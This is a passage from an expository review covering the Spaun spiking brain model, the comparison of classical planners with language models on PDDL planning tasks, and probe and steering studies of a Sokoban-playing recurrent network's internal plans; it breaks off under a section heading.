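The software picks the decoders that minimise the squared error over sample values of x. Suppose x is a single number between −1 and 1, and two neurons fire at 100 × (1 + x) and 100 × (1 − x) spikes per second. When x is 0.4 they fire at 140 and 60. With decoders of 0.005 and −0.005, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

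Different decoders on the same neurons compute a function of x. These two neurons can only produce straight lines, so they cannot compute x², but a large population with varied, curved responses can approximate it. The connection weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next population is i's decoder for the chosen function multiplied by j's encoder and gain. The designer specifies what each connection should compute and the software calculates the weights, so nobody has to train the network. A population can also feed its decoded vector back into itself, which gives Spaun a memory that fades with time.

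Spaun's vectors are called semantic pointers. In the 2023 talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith explains that they are semantic because similar images get similar vectors, and pointers because each vector is a compressed stand-in for fuller data, like a pointer in computer science. Layers modelled on the visual cortex compress the 784 pixels of a handwritten 2 to 50 numbers that still reflect the handwriting. Another mapping turns these into a vector for the concept TWO, whatever the handwriting. In the list task, Spaun binds TWO to its position in the list and adds the result to working memory, as in the table above. To answer, it unbinds the positions one by one and expands each digit into a path for the pen and then into forces at the arm's joints.

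### Choosing the next step

Spaun uses a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to control when it stores information and when it writes. *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (2021), a history of the underlying model, notes that the model handles action selection in every task Spaun performs.

Each possible action has a utility, a number that is high when the contents of the cortex match the action's condition. *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026), which reuses the circuit for a robot, explains that the circuit's output neurons fire constantly and suppress every action. A high utility for one action silences the output neurons for that action, which releases it while the others stay blocked.

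Most of Spaun's actions open or close routes between areas. While digits arrive, the winning action routes their vectors into working memory. When a question mark appears, another action wins and sends the contents of memory towards the arm. Each change of route alters what the cortex holds, which alters the utilities and leads to the next action. This resembles Soar's production rules and decision cycle, except that matching is graded rather than exact. However, Spaun has no counterpart to Soar's impasse, so when two actions have equal utilities, it does not open a substate to work out which is better.

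In a demonstration shown in Eliasmith's talk, the later Spaun 2.0 carries out several such steps in sequence. From the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 4, the model works out the rule "add two". Asked for the second digit of the list 4 7 2, it writes 7. It then applies the rule to the whole list and writes 6 9 4. Finally, it applies the rule to the position from the earlier question, 2, and gets 4. The last two answers depend on results the model kept from earlier steps, which is deliberation in the sense used here.

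### Eight tasks and the comparison with people

The original eight tasks are copying a digit in the handwriting shown, recognising a digit, learning which of three gambles gives the most reward, recalling a list, counting, answering questions about a list, completing a pattern of symbols (applying the pattern in "0 0 7 4 → 7 4" to a new case) and completing number series. An "A" followed by a number identifies the task, and each image appears for 150 milliseconds. Nobody alters the model between tasks, although some of its connection weights change during the gambling task as it learns from rewards.

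List recall offers the closest comparison between Spaun and people. The 2012 paper by Eliasmith and colleagues reports 40 runs at each list length from four to seven digits. Like people, Spaun was most accurate on the first and last items, whereas a perfect symbol store would have recalled every list without error. Of the 22 average scores from the human experiment, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. A perfect match would put about 21 inside, though the human averages also have sampling error. The result is some evidence for the model because its builders took the time constants that govern its dynamics from measurements of neurotransmitters and did not tune them to the human scores.

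Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of figures. Spaun gets a version with digits, such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?". It uses binding in reverse to compute a vector for the change from each item to the next. It then averages these vectors over the examples and applies the average to the last item. The particular pattern is new to Spaun, and no connection weights change while it solves the problem.

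Spaun scored 88%, after an adjustment to match the human test, and people average 89% on the comparable items. Those items are only the 5 of the 36 matrices that need a single induction rule. People also choose among printed answers, so they would score 13% by guessing, while Spaun writes its own answers. The scores support the claim that this mechanism can do induction on digits about as well as people do the simplest matrices, but they provide little evidence about intelligence tests in general.

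Spaun recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy, compared with about 98% for people. Its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits, and it cannot learn a completely new task. The paper claims novelty more for combining the tasks than for any single result. That seems right, since many earlier models handled one of these tasks but no spiking network had handled all eight.

### What a second of thought costs

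Every simulated second of the original model took about two and a half hours on a large computing cluster, according to Mundy, in *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*. Gosmann and Eliasmith put it at two hours. They timed an updated version with almost four million neurons on one computer:

| How the simulation ran | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Standard software | 8,926 seconds |
| Same software, with similar operations merged | 1,886 seconds |
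| Parallel software on the computer's two processors | 286 seconds |
| Parallel software on its graphics chip | 66 seconds |

They also ran the model without neurons, computing each function exactly. This still took 7,723 seconds on the standard software, so most of the delay came from looping over nearly a million small operations and very little from the spikes. Larger clusters helped less than expected. nengo_mpi's *Benchmarks* suggests that the software could not divide some parts of Spaun containing many thousands of neurons, so the simulation can run only as fast as the processor with the largest part.

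The method saves some work. Two populations of 1,000 neurons have a million possible connections between them, but if they exchange a vector of ten numbers, the simulator needs only 20,000 encoder and decoder values. Even so, neurons are an inefficient way to do algebra. Gosmann and Eliasmith used 500 neurons per dimension for circular convolution, so binding one pair of 500-number vectors took 250,000 neurons. By comparison, an ordinary program stores a list of seven digits in a few bytes.

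Neuromorphic chips are designed for this kind of load. They consist of many small processors, each with its own memory, that communicate by sending spikes. Mundy found that Spaun's mathematics was poorly suited to one such machine, SpiNNaker, and reorganised the computation so that a core component needed only a twentieth of the processors. Mundy concludes in the thesis that Spaun could run in real time, 9,000 times faster than the original. Part of that speedup comes from the reorganisation rather than the chips.

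Sandia National Laboratories, in the United States, received a SpiNNaker 2 system in early 2025 that can model 175 million neurons, 70 times as many as the first Spaun (Sandia News). Spaun itself has grown much less. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a version with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks, which can process colour images and adapt to unfamiliar forces on its arm. *Heterogeneous computing platform for real-time robotics* (Fil, Sandamirskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a theremin-playing robot that uses Spaun 2.0 for its memory tasks. Spaun 2.0 ran on a server of conventional graphics chips, while a neuromorphic chip, Intel's Loihi 2, tracked the human player's hands.

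The efficiency of a simulation depends on its energy use as well as its speed. Senk (2026) describes a benchmark that checks whether a simulation reproduces the reference activity, then plots computing time against the energy used each time a spike crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons. For a widely used model of a small patch of cortex, time and energy both fell about a hundredfold within a few years. Simulations on conventional processors and graphics chips also improved, so comparing a new neuromorphic chip with old software can exaggerate the chip's contribution.

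### Reading and damaging Spaun

Videos of Spaun show thought bubbles over its brain areas, containing the spikes and a label such as "TWO". To produce the label, the software decodes a vector from the spikes and takes its dot product with the vector for each concept in the model's vocabulary. The model uses the decoded vector but not the label. The decoders are factors in the connection weights, so the vector an observer decodes is essentially the one the next population of neurons receives. A probe on a trained network, by contrast, may decode information that the network doesn't use.

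This legibility depends on the network's layers holding the vectors that the designer specified. *NengoDL* (2018) describes software that starts from a hand-designed network and adjusts all its parameters by gradient descent. The test network stored pairs such as "shape: circle" and had to answer "circle" when given "shape". Training improved its recall, most when the network had few neurons. But training minimizes error only in the final answer, so the layers in between may no longer hold exactly the specified vectors.

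Users can change what Spaun does by showing it a different task label, and Spaun 2.0 also accepts simple instructions, such as to write an 8 when shown a police car. For a task outside its repertoire, a designer has to add new actions or components and recalculate the connections. This is more work than adding a rule to Soar, but the designer still edits a readable description, and the software calculates the weights.

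Damage to simulated neurons has more gradual effects than deleting a rule. In *BioSpaun*, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) replaced the simple neurons in part of the visual system with detailed ones, each with 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. Digit recognition accuracy stayed at 94%. They then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire. With half the channels blocked, accuracy hardly fell. With 72% blocked, it fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing.

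In a second experiment, the builders blocked about 20% of the channels in a frontal area that keeps track of the current task. When the model had to count on from a starting digit, it began normally but often lost the task partway and wrote nothing. When it had to recall a list, it stored the digits correctly and began to write, but accuracy was at chance after the second item. Because the builders knew what the damaged area represented, they could trace both to the loss of the task state, even though from outside the failures look like separate problems with counting and with memory for digits. The experiment does not show that a real brain would fail this way.

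### Copying the wiring instead

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, dismissed Spaun, saying "It's not a brain model". BioSpaun addresses his complaint that Spaun's neurons are too simple, but not the deeper complaint that its connections come from its designers' theory of what each area does. A good score shows that neurons could remember a list this way, but people's neurons may do it differently.

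The opposite approach is to copy the connections from a real brain without using a theory. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) did this for an adult fruit fly, using a wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses linking the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections, and fitted the whole network onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than those on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active, because such chips compute little where there are no spikes.

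The neurons in this model are even more uniform than Spaun's. They all follow the same equation with the same time constants, every signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and the weights never change. As a test, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons for a simulated second, and activity spread to a few hundred others. They compared the firing rates on the chips with those in a conventional simulation of the same model, so the test validates the chips but not how closely the model resembles a fly.

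Evidence on the likeness comes from the model they copied, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and that a fly needs to start feeding. This is evidence that a model built from a wiring diagram can reproduce something of interest, but feeding involves a short path from taste to movement and is very different from recalling a list or completing a pattern. Bekolay and colleagues doubt that cognition will ever emerge from models built only from such data, though they are not neutral because they developed the rival approach.

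Even a perfect copy of the fly's brain would still need to be explained. A run of the fly model records which neurons fired and when. Unlike Spaun's spikes, these come with no vocabulary, so researchers must find out what the neurons represent before they can decode the spikes into "sugar" or "extend the mouthparts". They can silence simulated neurons one at a time and see what stops, just as they ablate parts of a language model, but the results are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The wiring diagram also omits much of what determines behaviour at a given moment. A hungry fly and a full one may have the same wiring and still treat sugar differently, but this model has no variable for hunger. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, yet they still cannot derive all of the worm's behaviour from it.

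## Planning problems: search programs against language models

Unlike Soar's water-jug agent, Spaun cannot simulate an action before taking it. Classical planners are programs that specialise in this kind of lookahead. They need an exact description of the task, which people usually write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A separate program can check any proposed plan against that description, so researchers can score planners and language models exactly on the same problems.

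### A task written in PDDL

A PDDL description consists of two files. All tasks of one kind share the domain file, which defines the types of object, the predicates (properties and relations that can be true or false) and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the goal and the facts true at the start. A state is the set of facts true at one moment.

In Blocksworld, the standard teaching example, a robot arm rearranges blocks one at a time. The predicates record which block is on which, which blocks are on the table, which are clear (with nothing on top), and whether the arm is empty or holding something. There are four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. In PDDL the last of these looks like this:

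```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The question marks indicate placeholders, which the planner fills with actual blocks. The action is possible only if all its preconditions are true. Its effects add two facts to the state, remove three and leave the rest unchanged.

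### Searching with an estimate

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. Three blocks and an arm have only 22 possible states, so a planner could explore them all. But ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways even when the arm is empty, so planners use a heuristic to decide which states to explore first.

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) describes a Blocksworld heuristic whose core counts two actions for each misplaced block, one to lift it and one to place it, and subtracts one if the arm is already holding a block. A block is misplaced if it, or any block under it, is not where the goal requires. At the start all three blocks are misplaced, so the estimate is 6.

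| Situation | Possible actions, with the estimate after each |
|---|---|
| C on A, B on the table | unstack C (5); pick up B (5) |
| Arm holds C | put C on the table (4); put C on B (6); put C back on A (6) |
| All three on the table | pick up B (3); pick up A (3); pick up C (5) |
| Arm holds B | put B on C (2); put B on A (4); put B back (4) |
| B on C, A on the table | pick up A (1); unstack B (3) |
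| Arm holds A | put A on B (0); put A back (2) |

In the first row, picking up B and unstacking C tie with an estimate of 5. If the planner tries picking up B, it can then only put B back or stack it on C. Both lead to an estimate of 6, so it returns to unstacking C. Similarly, in the third row, picking up A looks as good as picking up B but leads to nothing better than a 4. The resulting plan has six actions, the first in each row.

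This method, greedy best-first search, always explores the state with the lowest estimate next. Hill climbing is simpler. It keeps no list of alternatives and moves only to a state with a lower estimate, so it would have got stuck after picking up B. A third method, A*, adds the number of actions already taken to the estimate, so it takes the whole length of a plan into account. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the number of actions remaining, A* always finds a shortest plan. The heuristic above is admissible because every misplaced block must be lifted and put down at least once.

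Three properties distinguish these methods:

- A planner is sound if every plan it returns works.
- It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists.
- It is optimal if the plan it returns is always a cheapest one.

Greedy best-first search is sound and, given enough time and memory, complete, but it isn't optimal. Hill climbing is sound but incomplete. A* with an admissible heuristic is sound, complete and optimal. A language model that writes a plan directly has none of these properties, although a checking program can restore soundness by rejecting the plans that fail.

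### From no tasks solved to 245

From 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published influential studies in which language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. Their PlanBench test includes Blocksworld problems that have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. Replacing the meaningful names in the task made the models fail almost completely. This fitted the view that the models were imitating how plans look without working out what each action would do. In a 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help a planner.

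That was a fair description of models at the time. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp repeated the exercise with newer models and much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no access to tools. The program VAL checked every plan. The competing planners included LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes per task.

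In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name of an action, predicate or object with a random string.

| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
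| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall, but the results differed widely between domains. The model solved 44 tasks to the planner's 23 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and 45 to 30 in Spanner, where a worker collects tools to tighten nuts. In both domains, repeating a short pattern of actions many times works well. The planner won by 31 to 16 in Rovers, where several vehicles share out scientific work, and by 22 to 15 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain in advance would have solved 253 tasks, so the overall ranking depends considerably on the mix of domains. The results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan. Some of their valid plans ran to hundreds of steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

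Replacing the names with random strings tests whether a model works from the rules or from the meanings of the words. A reader can infer a lot about Blocksworld from "unstack" and "clear" before seeing any rules, whereas a planner treats them as arbitrary labels, so its score doesn't change when they are replaced. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. All three therefore got some help from the words, but Gemini, the best of them, needed very little. Part of the drop may come from copying errors, since random strings are probably harder to copy accurately over hundreds of steps.

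A model may still recognise a planning problem after it has been renamed. Corrêa and colleagues inspected Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the renamed domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, from the structure of the rules alone. It could then have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. But it lost only seven tasks in the four domains it never identified, the same number as in the four it recognised, so recall of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its performance.

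The reasoning also shows that in Blocksworld the model often put every block on the table and built the goal towers from there. This always works and needs hardly any search, but it can waste moves when part of a tower is already right. The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding a shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners remain far ahead at it.

### What each attempt costs

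The planners in this comparison ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues say the two approaches differ by orders of magnitude in energy use and running time, though they did not measure energy use. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the names in a task were replaced with meaningless ones, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

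The time advantage can reverse on very large problems. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 problems they had chosen to be hard for planners, 48 in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms. The model solved all 96, in about 102 seconds each. Fast Downward, a widely used planning system, solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within the 300-second limit, and another planner, OPTIC, solved 22 and 31.

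These figures show that GPT-5.2 could handle large problems in two domains, but they are a weak guide to how planners compare with language models in general. Both domains can be solved at any size with a simple procedure, so a model that has learned it only has to apply it without mistakes. Fast Downward also has many search settings, and Fan and colleagues do not say which they used. The choice can greatly affect how many problems it solves. On a similar gripper domain, *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) found that Fast Downward solved every problem within 300 seconds when any good plan would do, but only 27% within 30 minutes when it had to find an optimal one.

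Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Granite models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of question about planning tasks. Statistical analysis of the answers pointed to two separate abilities. One is reasoning about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is reasoning about the whole space of states, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must be true at some point in every plan. For example, every plan for the three-block problem must at some point make "the arm holds C" true.

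Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. When the models had to name an action that could never become possible, they answered correctly about 3% of the time. Huang and colleagues then gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a complete and correct list of reachable states. On questions about which facts were reachable, its accuracy rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because it misdescribed the problem in code. Across all eight kinds of question, the answer was correct whenever the program's list was correct.

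This doesn't contradict the success of Gemini and GPT-5, which are different and probably much larger models. The tasks also differ, because solving a planning problem takes only one path to the goal, which a good recipe may be enough to find, while showing that something is unreachable means ruling out every path, which exhaustive search does well.

### Writing the search guide once

A language model that plans directly repeats the full computation for every task. A hybrid approach uses the model once per domain to write code that an ordinary processor can run on any number of tasks. The code may be a complete planner or a heuristic for a standard search.

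Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Python heuristics that are good enough for hill climbing. A heuristic passes if, in every state that hill climbing could reach, at least one action leads to a lower estimate and no action that lowers the estimate leads to a dead end. A program checks for violations on a set of small training tasks. When it finds one, it returns the state where the heuristic failed, along with the estimates for that state and its neighbours, and the model tries again.

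One repair involved a problem in which block 1 stands on block 2, block 3 stands on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. Gemini's first heuristic estimated 4 moves from the starting state, two for each misplaced block. Lifting either block, the only possible first move, raised the estimate to 5, because the code counted a covered destination only once the block was lifted. Hill climbing therefore stopped at once. The repaired heuristic adds 2 at the start because each block is in the other's way. The estimate now begins at 6, the number of moves actually needed, and falls to 5 after the first move.

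The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain. On 900 larger test tasks from ten domains, hill climbing with its heuristics solved an average of 623 over three runs. Greedy best-first search with FF, a standard heuristic that works in any domain, solved 298. Of the 2,700 hill-climbing runs, only one stopped because no neighbouring state had a lower estimate, and all the other failures were timeouts. This is strong evidence that the heuristics remain reliable well beyond the sizes on which the checker had tested them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on the next task.

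GenePlan, developed at J.P. Morgan, has the language model write the whole planner. GPT-4o proposes Python programs, a validator tests their plans on five to ten training tasks, and the programs with the shortest average plans go back into the prompt for the next attempt. The best program after ten generations becomes the planner. This process takes 645 seconds and costs $1.82 per domain on average, and each new plan then takes 0.49 seconds. The plans are nearly as short as those Fast Downward finds with a limit of 30 minutes. On a scale where 1 means matching the best plan that any method found, GenePlan averaged 0.91 and Fast Downward 0.93.

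Whether the initial outlay pays off depends on how many tasks there are and how slow the alternative is:

number of tasks needed = time to write the planner ÷ (search time per task − new planner's time per task)

In a domain about trading goods, Fast Downward took 394 seconds per task and GenePlan's program took 0.15 seconds. GenePlan also needed 654 seconds of preparation, but its total time was lower by the second task. In a hiking domain, Fast Downward took only 2.7 seconds per task, and GenePlan would need 355 tasks to make up for its preparation time.

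GenePlan depends on the domain having a simple general strategy. Sokoban has none, because one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-4o tried to write a search algorithm for Sokoban, but it solved no problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them. GenePlan also failed in every domain when Murray and colleagues replaced the names with generic ones such as "action1". A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might well do better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro depended much less on names.

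### Adding a proof

None of these programs guarantees a shortest plan. To guarantee one, A* needs a heuristic that never overestimates the distance to the goal in any state of any task, which testing cannot establish. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol writes both a heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates. The model writes both in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The proof is about the same code that the planner runs, rather than a separate version that could differ from it.

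The proof has to show that the estimate is zero in every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. The three-block heuristic meets both conditions. At the goal no block is misplaced, so the estimate is zero. Lifting a misplaced block lowers the estimate by one, putting it in its final place lowers it by one more, and no action lowers it by more than one. Getting from 6 to 0 therefore takes at least six actions, and the same argument works from any other state.

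GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates for all 13 domains, taking an average of 69.8 minutes and $17.30 per domain. Three of the domains were new and unpublished, so the model could not have seen them in training. With a limit of 300 seconds per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks optimally, compared with 272 for Scorpion, the strongest existing optimal planner. This result also required heuristics that guide the search well. A heuristic that always returns zero never overestimates but gives no guidance, and LeanPlan solved only 162 tasks with one that is almost as uninformative.

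The largest gain came in Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30. In this domain, a worker walks a one-way path, and each spanner works only once. LeanPlan's heuristic compares the number of loose nuts with the number of spanners the worker carries or can still reach, and rejects a state if there are too few spanners. Scorpion did better in several other domains, including Transport and Sokoban, so code written for a domain doesn't always beat a good general method.

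Finding optimal plans is still much harder than finding any valid plan. LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition tasks optimally, less than half as many as the hill-climbing heuristics solved in the same time when plans did not have to be optimal.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the tasks, for example that no two blocks stand directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks. The same checks revealed an error in a published training task, which listed a floor tile as both clear and occupied by a robot. The guarantee relies on the correctness of Lean itself and of the program that reads the PDDL files, and LeanPlan can't certify that a task has no solution. The guarantee also applies only to the task as described, so a proven plan can still fail in practice if the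 description leaves out a wall.

### Changing one rule

Suppose block B is fragile, and nothing may ever stand on it. PDDL can express this with one extra precondition on the stacking action. Newer versions of the language can also state such rules separately, and Fan and colleagues give the example of a ban on placing anything on fragile blocks. Every plan from a sound planner that supports the rule will then obey it. The original goal, which requires A to be on B, is now impossible, and a complete search can prove this by exploring the 14 remaining states.

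A user can add the same sentence to a language model's prompt, and a good model will probably comply. But only a checker can confirm that it did, and the model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Training can make compliance more likely. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on plans that obeyed safety rules, then rewarded it based on a validator's assessment of the plans it generated. On 200 small test problems, its success rate rose from about 1% to 95.5%. Only one plan broke a safety rule, though a search program that enforces the rules would produce none that did.

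Code written by a language model falls in between. A GenePlan program has its strategy built in, so one that stacks blocks on B would keep doing so until someone edited it or generated a new one. A heuristic that gave a lower bound on plan length would still give one, because forbidding an action can't make the shortest plan shorter. LeanPlan would nevertheless reject the new domain, because it accepts only the exact set of actions that its proof covers. That is inconvenient here, but the same check would catch a change that made the old estimate too high, such as an arm that can lift two blocks at once.

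Each system leaves a different kind of evidence about how it chose a plan. A planner can record every state it explored and the estimate for each, as in the table above. On a large task the record may have millions of rows, and the only reason for a choice is usually that the state had the lowest estimate. Generated Python explains more because it contains the strategy itself, for example that two blocks are in each other's way or that the worker is short of spanners. But Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp warn that free-form code is harder to interpret and verify than a heuristic built from a fixed set of features. When a language model writes a plan directly, an inspector has the prompt, the plan and perhaps the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model produced the plan.

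### Whether a separate symbolic solver is necessary

These results bear on a wider dispute about whether capable AI needs explicit symbolic reasoning. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that it does. They point out that a logical argument stays valid when someone swaps its symbols for others, while language models often make mistakes on slight variations of familiar problems. They conclude that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". They also stress that a network that outputs probabilities cannot guarantee that it will follow a rule.

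On the opposing view, explicit reasoning makes up for what a simplified model of the world leaves out, so systems with richer models will need less of it. Symbols would remain important mainly as an interface through which people state what they want and check what they get.

The random names test Belle and Marcus's argument from substitution almost directly, and the newest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly passed. Without a solver or any tools, it solved 231 tasks with meaningless names. Belle and Marcus's evidence on planning comes from 2022, and the claim that a language model can't plan without a separate solver no longer holds. Their point about guarantees has held up much better. Gemini's score counts only the plans that VAL accepted, and LeanPlan's guarantee of a shortest plan comes from Lean's proof checker and A*, not from GPT-5.6 Sol's own assessment of its work.

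The opposing view fits the rise from GPT-3.5's zero to GPT-5's 205. It also fits Gemini's longer reasoning after the names were removed, since Gemini then had less information to start from. But it has trouble explaining why search is necessary. A Sokoban puzzle is hard because the moves combine in so many ways, and a richer description would not change that, since the PDDL description is already complete. LeanPlan also uses symbols for more than connecting the machine to its users, because a symbolic search finds every plan.

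Some of the disagreement is about what counts as explicit symbolic reasoning. Gemini used tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which are also symbols, to record intermediate results and work out the next step. If that counts, the model did a lot of symbolic reasoning without a separate solver, and both sides can cite the result as support.

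## A Sokoban-playing network: a plan found in the activations

Gemini did much of its planning in written tokens, but a network can also plan without producing text. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues described one that plays Sokoban. They trained it only with rewards, without giving it a planning procedure or a model of the game. Other researchers later found its plans in its activations and could draw them as arrows on the board.

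### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so some pushes can't be undone. Guez and colleagues used boards of 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. They generated 900,000 training levels, plus medium and hard sets of levels that earlier networks had repeatedly failed to solve.

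The network first converts the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. Three layers then process this grid, each holding 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. A layer updates each square from the three-by-three block around it, using the same small table of weights, or kernel, everywhere on the board. The network runs all three layers three times before every move, and the third layer's output returns to the first after each pass, or tick. The activations also carry over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished plan. A small final network turns the activations into a probability for each of the four directions.

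In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a close copy with 1.29 million parameters. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. The training is "model-free" because it doesn't require the network to predict what a move will do.

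### More time before the first move

The original network solved 99% of the standard test levels after a billion training steps. Three networks designed with some planning structure solved between 56% and 84% under the same conditions. The original network's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on.

A planner should also do better with more time. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. The share of medium levels solved rose by about 5%. In the copy, six extra steps (18 ticks) raised the share by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels solved only with the extra time, the agent without it had typically placed its first box about four moves too early.

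The agent also gains computing time without any help. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move lowers its score. Most of these detours begin in the first five moves. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones, and the network's plan improved 60% faster during detours than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers trained versions that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking, waiting replaced much of the circling. These results are good evidence that training rewarded the circling because it gives the network more time to compute.

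Memory between moves also seems to reduce the number of layers an agent needs. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents with roughly equal computing budgets. Agents with memory did best with two to four layers per move, while the best agent without memory needed eight and still scored lower.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Good play and a benefit from waiting could both come from elaborate rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the activations of their own trained copy of the network. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". Each probe was given only the 32 numbers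 that one layer held for that square. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse, so the successful ones were using information that the network had already computed.

When the answers were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive ticks, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, a direct but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

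To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

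| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. The last row for boxes is therefore the clearest evidence, because the probe's vectors worked about 20 times as often as random ones there. The levels were also simple, and the researchers made the 200 of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

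On hard levels from the standard set, Taufeeque and colleagues had less success with a more precise edit. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. For edits to the agent's own planned direction, the figures were 7% and 21%. If they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan, because the rest of the board still held evidence against the inserted one. This helps the agent play well but makes it harder to control.

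### Channels that store moves

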